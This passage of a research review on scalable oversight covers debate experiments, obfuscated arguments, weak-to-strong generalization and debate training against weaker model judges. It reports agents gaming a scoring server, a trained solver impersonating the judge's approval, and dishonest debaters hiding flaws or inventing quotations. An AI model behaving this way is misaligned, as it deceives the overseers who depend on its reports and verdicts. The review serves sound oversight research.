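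| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points, so it didn't mainly help people who were already on the right side. The abstract can give that impression because it highlights gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Those figures are debate's lead over consultancy, and the lead among sceptics wasn't statistically significant. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

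A single persuasive model can also talk people out of a correct answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept the right answer. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong less often when the model had an opponent, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

The experiment is a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than its design suggests. Before any argument, sceptics were right on 62.0% of the claims in the debate sessions and mainstream judges on 64.2%, so people's general view of the pandemic barely predicted their accuracy on specific claims. Carro and colleagues tied their claims more closely to the judges' mistaken beliefs, and their human judges started below even odds. Debate helped in both experiments, which is some evidence that it can correct human misconceptions,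 but the judges in Rahman's study closed less than a fifth of the gap between their starting accuracy and a perfect score.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate helps a layperson only if the honest debater can point to the mistake. In 2020, researchers tried debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often hide the mistake in an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can tell which.

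*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the problem with prime numbers. The following version is slightly simplified:

1. Someone multiplies two enormous secret primes and asks whether the result is prime. The right answer is no.
2. Bob, the honest debater, runs a quick test that shows the number has a factor. The test doesn't find the factor.
3. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into four ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false.
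4. Bob has to choose a claim to challenge. Choosing correctly means factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He guesses, and has one chance in four of being right.
5. Alice divides the range he chose into four smaller ranges, and so on. If Bob guesses wrong even once, all of Alice's later claims are true.
6. After ten rounds, the judge checks the small claim that remains. Bob has about one chance in a million of having reached the flaw, so the judge almost always finds that the claim is true and rules for Alice.

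In such a debate, Alice never has to defend the false step. The cross-examination described for hidden stories depends on Bob naming that step, so it fails here.

Bob could tell the judge that he knows there is a mistake but can't find it. This might work with prime numbers, because the judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is easy even when factoring it is hard. It is less convincing in physics, since Alice can say the same about Bob's argument. A correct explanation of how a ball swings on a string may also have a hundred steps, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that one of them must be wrong.

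The judge can't easily tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one by checking steps. If an obfuscated argument has 100 steps and one flaw, a judge who inspects five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees only correct steps, as in an honest argument. Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because an honest debater may need a long one to explain an expert's conclusion to a layperson.

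An experiment with hidden stories would probably not reveal any of this. A false claim about a story usually conflicts with some sentence in it, and the honest debater, who has read the whole story, can find that sentence in minutes. In the physics debates, the judge could follow each step and the debaters were equally expert, but finding the flaw was far harder than knowing that one existed.

Most experiments with lay judges would probably miss obfuscation too. Carro's debaters had three turns of 100 words each, which leaves little room for a hundred-step argument. To see obfuscation, experimenters need problems with long solutions, enough space to write them out, and debaters with a strong reason to win.

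### Making the dishonest debater find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol that no longer requires the honest debater to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides the main claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim until it reaches one small enough for a human to judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors.

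In the prime number example, Bob would assign a probability of 75% to each of Alice's four claims, while adding that he expects exactly one of them to be false. To earn points, Alice would have to find a claim for which 75% is wrong. If she picks one at random and says that Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false:

$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

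On average she gains nothing, because her inability to find the false claim, which protected her in an ordinary debate, now prevents her from winning.

The cost is that Bob can also express vague doubt about a sound argument. Suppose an honest proof has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. Bob can give each step a 5% chance of being false, which looks reasonable, and yet claim that these chances never overlap, so that some step is certain to be false. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

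$$\rho \times \varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is a number that should be small. For the 20-step proof, it is 20. For a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do, it is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can on average hold off a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects arguments that are correct but unstable. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it could exclude a lot of mathematics, so the paper suggests asking debaters for Lean proofs of such claims.

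The guarantee is also limited in practice because the estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims in each round. That term is about 4,000 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so each round can contain only a few. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected. The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments on people or language models. It is still unknown whether laypeople could judge the final claims and whether real scientific arguments are stable enough.

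### What an expert can teach

One reason to expect an upward bias from expertise gaps is that human experts, such as surgeons and lawyers, learned from teachers and textbooks, in concepts that people had already found ways to explain. One of Recchia's Lojban questions asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differ only in that one uses *klaku*, which means to weep, and the other uses *krixa*, which means to scream. A layperson who knows no Lojban can therefore check the answer with just two dictionary entries.

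A superhuman system may know things that nobody has explained, so protocols that rely on explanation will look better when tested on subjects that already have good explanations.

Each question also comes with an answer that specialists or published sources confirm. An honest debater can draw on that support, and a judge can search for it. Bowman and colleagues also note that similar multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in some sense been trained for the task. They expect oversight to matter most on tasks that are less like a model's training.

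Most of the models were not trying hard to deceive, either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made honest mistakes in Recchia's experiments, and Rahman's debaters, like those in most debate experiments, had not been trained to persuade their judges.

### Who would really do the overseeing

Using laypeople as overseers biases estimates of how well oversight works downward. An AI developer checking a dangerous system would be unlikely to rely on online workers paid a few dollars and given seven minutes per question. It could employ specialists, train them for months, give them AI assistance and let them consult one another. Recchia and colleagues concede that the confirmation bias they observed may not carry over to expert judges, who would find the evaluation easier.

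Differences between individuals support the same conclusion. The two best performers in Recchia's ten-person group outscored all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and the two participants Bowman excluded did better alone than the best model. A developer choosing its overseers carefully would look for such people, but experimenters either average their results with everyone else's or exclude them.

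Better overseers may not remove the bias, however. Participants in the main experiment had already completed a trial task, and some had a large financial incentive to be right, yet they still became more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges may assume that a model is competent, which is reasonable for most of its answers. A specialist who has seen a system give correct answers for a year might well defer to it more readily than a freelancer who started using it last week.

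We can only guess at the size of the downward bias, because none of these experiments gave the same debates to laypeople and specialists. That comparison would be fairly simple to run. The specialists would need questions slightly beyond their own knowledge, since otherwise they would just answer them, and the experiment should measure how often each group accepts a wrong answer. If trained specialists with AI assistance did as badly as the freelancers, the weakness would lie in the protocol. But specialists are expensive and slow to recruit, and many researchers have instead replaced the human overseer with a small language model.

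## Using a weaker model as the overseer

An experiment with human overseers usually takes weeks because the researcher has to recruit people, teach them the protocol, give them time on each question, and start again whenever the protocol changes. With a small language model as the overseer, it can take a few hours. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the human experiments produced 507 judgments and the experiments with model judges produced more than 75,000.

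Researchers call this substitution artificial sandwiching. In a typical version, a small model judges a debate between two larger models about exam questions that the small model can't answer by itself. This saves time and money. It also widens the choice of tasks, because a task no longer has to be hard for people, only for some weakened model that can still make a real attempt at the overseer's job.

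### Two models with the same goals

Replacing the human overseer with a weaker model can remove the need for oversight from the experiment. A small chat model and a large one from the same developer have had similar training and probably have similar goals. If they differ only in ability, the small model should pass every question to the large one and accept the answer. A person supervising a superhuman system can't assume that it shares their goals.

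Experimenters therefore add the conflict themselves, for example by assigning a consultant the wrong answer. This suits debate and consultancy, which need someone to defend a falsehood, but not protocols in which the overseer just uses a larger model as a resource.

One suggestion for controlling the conflict is to use chess programs. A weak program plays with advice from a strong one, but with some fixed probability the advice is a move from a third program that has learned to lose in ways a weak player won't notice. The weak program should always follow the advice if that probability is zero, but it needs some way to tell good advice from sabotage as the probability rises. The experimenter knows exactly how often the adviser misleads, which is hard to know for a chat model instructed to lie.

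Another objection is that a debate over two given answers skips a large part of supervision. Someone who asks a model for an essay has to convey what they want, and picking the better of two answers doesn't test that. Training a large model on a small model's labels comes somewhat closer to testing it, because the labels are the large model's only specification of the task.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

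Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples for the large one, and some of its labels were wrong. The small model labeled the examples without seeing any arguments or getting other help.

If the large model learned only to imitate the small one, it would repeat the small model's mistakes and recover none of the gap. Researchers hope it already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Flawed labels might then be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization.

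All the language models in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The paper measured how much of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct labels was recovered when the student trained on the teacher's labels instead. On 22 language benchmarks, plain training recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when the gap was small but was close to zero with the smallest teachers. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies human raters had preferred, the large models usually recovered about 10%. This result is the least encouraging because developers use such predictions to train their chatbots.

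Two changes helped. The first added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for staying confident in its own prediction when it disagreed with the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. The second, which helped mainly on the chess puzzles, used a series of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one. No method worked on all three tasks.

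When the gap was large, the student often began learning the teacher's mistakes before it had seen every label once, so its accuracy rose and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language benchmarks. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman system.

### Why a small teacher may be too easy a test

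Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the real case, and think that both could make their results look too good.

The first difference is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's errors. A future model that has read billions of pages written by people will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If human raters tend to approve long answers, such a model could quickly learn this and give the answers they would approve instead of what it knows. The large models in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a small neural network's mistakes. Larger students agreed with their teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though training pushed them to agree. That trend may not hold when the teacher is human.

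The second difference is that the strong model had already seen good human work on these tasks. Its pretraining text almost certainly included simple science questions with their answers, so the labels only had to elicit what it had learned from that text. Human text doesn't contain superhuman knowledge. A model might acquire such knowledge by trial and error, and it could be much harder to elicit with labels from people who don't have it.

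Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this advantage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had learned from images without labels, and the students still did far better than their teacher. This is somewhat reassuring, though people had presumably still thought up the categories. To address the first difference, they also suggest having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results look similar.

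### What nine automated researchers found

Anthropic has since used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as AI agents to raise the performance gap recovered by this method from 0.23 to 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored any idea it submitted. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The strong model had about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the weak one about half a billion.

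Anthropic then tested the agents' two best methods, developed on chat tasks, on mathematics and coding tasks the agents had not seen. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic attributes this partly to the limits of an early trial, which tested one idea with a simple scoring method, and says the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they had.

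A large part of the explanation is the server, which could return a score only because somebody already had the correct answers. The agents could therefore try hundreds of variations and keep whatever suited this pair of models. A developer supervising a superhuman system would have no such server. The 0.97 shows how far a method can go when its designers can check it against the correct answers, and the 0.47 and the null result on Claude Sonnet 4 are probably better guides to what would carry over.

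The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program against some tests. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which would otherwise have looked like very successful supervision by the weak teacher, even though it had played no part.

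### Measuring the gap in rating points

An experimenter who replaces the overseer with a model still has to decide how much weaker it should be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the gap in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer with rating $E_G$ and an opponent with rating $E_H$, where the overseer's chance of winning is

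$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model gets one rating for general ability and others for its skill at each role in each game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues then ask how skill at a particular game, $E_d$, depends on general ability, $g$. Their answer is a line with a plateau at each end:

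$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at tic-tac-toe. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill.

Because of the plateaus, two models can differ in general ability without differing at the task. The table shows three pairs, each 400 points apart in general ability, assuming that $g_1$ is 1,000, $g_2$ is 1,300, $\alpha$ is 1, and the same curve holds for both roles.

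| Overseer's general rating | Opponent's general rating | Gap in skill at the task | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1,500 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,300 | 1,700 | 0 | 50% |

An experimenter who used the first or third pair would think the protocol had handled a large gap, when there was no gap on the task.

Engels and colleagues checked the shape of the curve with a simple counting game that has a known best strategy. The weakest models did equally badly, the middle ones improved with general ability, and the strongest levelled off once they had found the strategy. They then tested debate, with the judge as overseer. On three of four question sets, the judge's skill rose with its general ability while the debaters' skill stayed flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. They expected the debaters' skill to stay flat because debaters compete against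 each other.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only about 60% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify a hidden liar), 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in computer code, and 9.4% for a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer. The rates fall further for larger gaps.

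Debate scores far higher than the others, but its 51.7% is less reassuring than it looks beside them, because a judge guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time. The figures also depend on lines fitted to today's models and on a measure of general ability that Engels and colleagues call imperfect, because voters may reward a pleasant style. A rating gap is broader than the gap created by hiding a story from the judge, but it can't show whether the weaker model would be unable to understand the stronger model's reasoning or would only be slower to work it out.

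### People and models judging the same kind of debate

Most researchers who use model judges assume that people would behave similarly. Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same set of debates. They wrote pairs of opposing statements for the debaters to defend, covering ten scientific and technological subjects such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Each human participant judged one case. They chose a statement, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

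| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. It is based on 92 of the 507 judgments, and the number of right answers rose from 38 to 53. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. About a third of those who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with about a tenth of those who started out right. Random second thoughts wouldn't produce that difference.

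The final score is still low, since 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Among the 45 people who began with a mistaken general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Debate corrected many errors but did not make anyone a reliable overseer. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialists checked them.

Two other experiments added a discussion after the debate. In one, participants talked in small groups, and accuracy went from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. In the other, each participant talked with two language models, and accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion. None of these changes was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues got the best human result without any discussion. They combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, weighted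 by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy after a debate. Judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in that pool. But consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than debate produced, without making them more accurate.

The model judges gave no such consistent picture. These are their results when the researchers gave them no opinion in advance:

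| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, were statistically significant. Two other small open models also got worse. The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is a bit too strong, since GPT-5.2 did. Still, nobody could have predicted the human result from this table.

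One reason is that the larger judge models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Before the debate, people were right half the time or less, whereas these judges were right about 85% to 93% of the time. The debaters outscore the judges on general benchmarks, but on this task the judges were near the upper plateau that Engels and colleagues describe, so the debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could confuse them.

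Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a particular general view, to put them in the same position as the mistaken people. About half the judges started out wrong, as intended, but they behaved quite differently from people. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a mistaken view went from 13.1% right to 8.1% after the debate, and those with a correct view went from 91.4% to 93.4%, so the debate pushed both groups further towards the view in their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a mistaken view instead improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Unlike the mistaken people, the models had been told to stay in character, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some judges may have been balancing these two instructions instead of revising a belief.

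Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best with a medium-sized capability gap between judge and debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models too weak to follow them. But the researchers also assume that people had the largest gap, and people benefited from debate, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the results. People and small models seem to be weak in different ways.

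Replacing people with models can therefore change an experiment's conclusion as well as its numbers. A researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 as the stand-in would have concluded that debate does harm, while one who used Gemini 2.5 Pro with opinions in its instructions would have reported a gain of about ten points. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case and had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% because copies in the minority tended to give in. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

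### Training against the judge

In all the debates above, the debaters only followed instructions. A developer using debate in practice would train the model on the judge's verdicts over many thousands of examples, and whatever behavior won would become more common. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran that kind of training with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.

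The task was competition-style mathematics. The trainee was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The trainee started slightly below that and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of training:

1. In the baseline, the trainee wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.
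2. In debate, the same model also played a critic, who saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic earned whatever the solver lost.
3. For the ceiling, a program compared the final answer with the correct one.

They used the correct answers to score the first two but never to train them. They tracked the judge's reliability by measuring the correlation between its verdicts and the truth.

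In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The solver had learned to win acceptance by writing comments in the judge's voice, as though the judge had already approved the solution or declared the problem faulty. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less.

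With a critic, the judge's reliability held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the ceiling:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Debate recovered 45% of the gap, though the gap was under five points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may have come from slower learning overall, which would also slow hacking. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

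### Why untrained tests flatter an overseer

Training a model against a judge teaches it to exploit the judge's weaknesses, while a test without training only measures how often the model does so by chance. Suppose a judge accepts any solution that contains the sentence "The judge has verified this", and an untrained model writes something similar once in a thousand answers. In a test on those answers, this weakness would affect at most 0.1% of the judgments. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, such behaviour went from rare to present in nearly every answer. This is a plain example of judge hacking, and a researcher who had stopped before training would have had no reason to expect it.

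Debate doesn't remove the problem, because the critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and soon won on nearly every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues got stable training only by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players. Testing the unlimited debate without training the players might not have revealed the hacking.

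The critic's instructions made little difference. Whether told to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solver, it often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end, instead complaining that a problem hadn't specified whether its numbers were real or complex. Instructions also had little lasting effect when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that won more often. This is a warning for artificial sandwiching experiments that add conflict through instructions, because a model told to lie or to be honest may stop doing so once it is rewarded for behaving differently.

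Judge hacking also generalises more easily than mathematical ability. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, mathematical ability carried over much less well to new problems, but the ability to win the judge's approval still carried over fairly well. They suggest that the judge may make similar errors across questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

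An experiment without training can overrate the overseer's reliability and still underrate debate's advantage over having no critic. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training, as the baseline judge failed and the debate judge didn't. Comparing the two judges before training would have missed most of this benefit.

Weakening the judge further, by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, made it succumb to hacking much sooner. Adding a second round, in which the solver answered the critic, raised accuracy to nearly that of the standard judge with one critique. The debate messages were still poor: with one round, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and with two, the solver replied in bold type and capital letters.

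### When the judge is worse than a person would be

Some of these failures look like faults of small language models. A person marking a mathematics paper would probably notice if every solution included a statement that the marker had already approved it. Kenton and colleagues also kept their judge fixed, so it couldn't learn from the experiments, whereas a human rater might have caught on after seeing the same trick a hundred times. People have exploitable habits too, such as the students' habit of writing only two or three simple tests for each program, but these may differ from the habits of language models.

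In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic in two ways. When rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do this reasonably well. When rewarded for getting the fixed judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, and much of the difficulty lay in getting the judge to accept its assessment. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to move from its initial judgement. If people are easier to persuade of a true point, the experiment understates how much debate could help them.

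The word limit may work in the same direction. It protects a judge that mistakes length for quality, but it also keeps the critic from fully explaining a subtle error, and a mathematician might well want the longer explanation.

This agrees with Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 suspicion that models judge debates poorly because their training rewards answering questions directly. Carro and colleagues' results fit it too, since Gemma had a fair idea of the answers before it read the arguments and did no better than chance afterwards. A poor result with a small judge is therefore weak evidence against a protocol. A good result is stronger evidence about the judge's side of the problem, because people would probably follow the arguments at least as well. But the upward bias may still affect it if nobody trained the debaters to win.

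Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and trainee have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman system. Two related models may overlook the same error, or one may be unusually good at finding phrases that sway the other. They also argue that this setup may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, the real overseer would share the small model's gullibility, so there is no reason to correct for it. For a developer that plans to rely on people, the obvious next step is to show trained debaters' arguments to human judges, who took no part in these training experiments.

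## How results change with the kind of gap

Most of the evidence on how a protocol's measured success changes with the kind of gap comes from two studies. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on tasks with and without hidden text. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information, and it helped some pairs of models but not others.

### Nine datasets and four judges

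Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million calls to language models. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. They sorted the datasets into three families:

| Family | Datasets | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA with an expert's explanation of the answer | The question and both answers, but not the text |
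| Closed | MMLU; GPQA without the explanation; GSM8K; TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models into common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles | Everything the debaters saw |
| Multimodal | MMMU, with college questions that include images | Everything the debaters saw |

The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The weakest judge was Gemma 7B, followed by GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were roughly level, and then Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, the only judge that could read images. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn.

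Debate beat consultancy in the extractive and closed families, when consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. For the image questions, the paper's main text calls consultancy significantly worse, while an appendix lists that family as the exception. The comparison with direct question answering depended much more on the kind of gap:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Closed questions, nothing hidden |
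|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. With four judges, a cautious researcher would want a p-value of about 0.0125 or less for each, so the one success on closed questions is weak evidence that debate helps. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). A laboratory that ran only the extractive tasks would have reported that debate helps three of the four judges, but with only the closed tasks it would probably have reported no effect.

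Every judge did best when it could read the hidden text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate about it between much stronger models. So the extractive tasks were within every judge's reading ability, and the experiment measured how much of a text a debate can convey.

The effect of debaters' persuasiveness also differs between the families. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. When the text was hidden, judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but on closed questions their accuracy hardly changed. The finding from QuALITY stories that persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth may therefore depend on the judge having no other source of information.

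### Where the judges went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates from the closed tasks in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, where the causes varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and one couldn't be settled without outside information.

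In the hidden stories, most of the wrong verdicts that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* examined involved an honest debater who had quoted the wrong passages, so the evidence did not reach the judge. In the logic puzzles, the judge had the evidence but misused it. Better debaters could fix only the first failure, and overseeing a superhuman system seems more likely to produce the second. The sample is small, though, and the judge was the same model as the debaters.

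### When the adviser chooses which answer to defend

Results also depend on whether the adviser can choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and an opponent must defend the other. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer for 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of the image questions.

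With these rules, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Judges of extractive questions were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate. This happened because consultancy judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which works well when it is usually right. Debate judges believed a correct debater slightly less often but rejected a wrong one much more often.

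Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the adviser is right, a share $r$:

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times a_{\text{right}} + (1 - r) \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $a_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is its accuracy when the adviser is wrong. As an invented example, suppose consultancy judges score 90% when the adviser is right and 10% when it is wrong, while debate judges score 80% and 50%. If the adviser is right 88% of the time ($r = 0.88$), consultancy judges are more accurate overall, at 80% to 76%. If it is right 60% of the time ($r = 0.60$), debate judges are more accurate, at 68% to 58%. Only $r$ differs between the two cases. Moving to harder questions widens the capability gap and lowers $r$ at the same time, so a researcher may attribute to the gap a change that comes from $r$.

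For safety the accuracy on wrong answers matters more than the total, so open debate's result is better than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps a judge mark a single proposed answer as correct or incorrect. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the exchange, then gives a verdict. In the baseline, open consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer, which defends a solution it produced itself.

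The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid had to match the answer exactly.

They scored judges by macro-F1. F1 for a verdict such as "correct" combines precision $P$, the share of those verdicts that were right, with recall $R$, the share of correct solutions that received one:

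$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If three-quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 and how often each model solved the problems by itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
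|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
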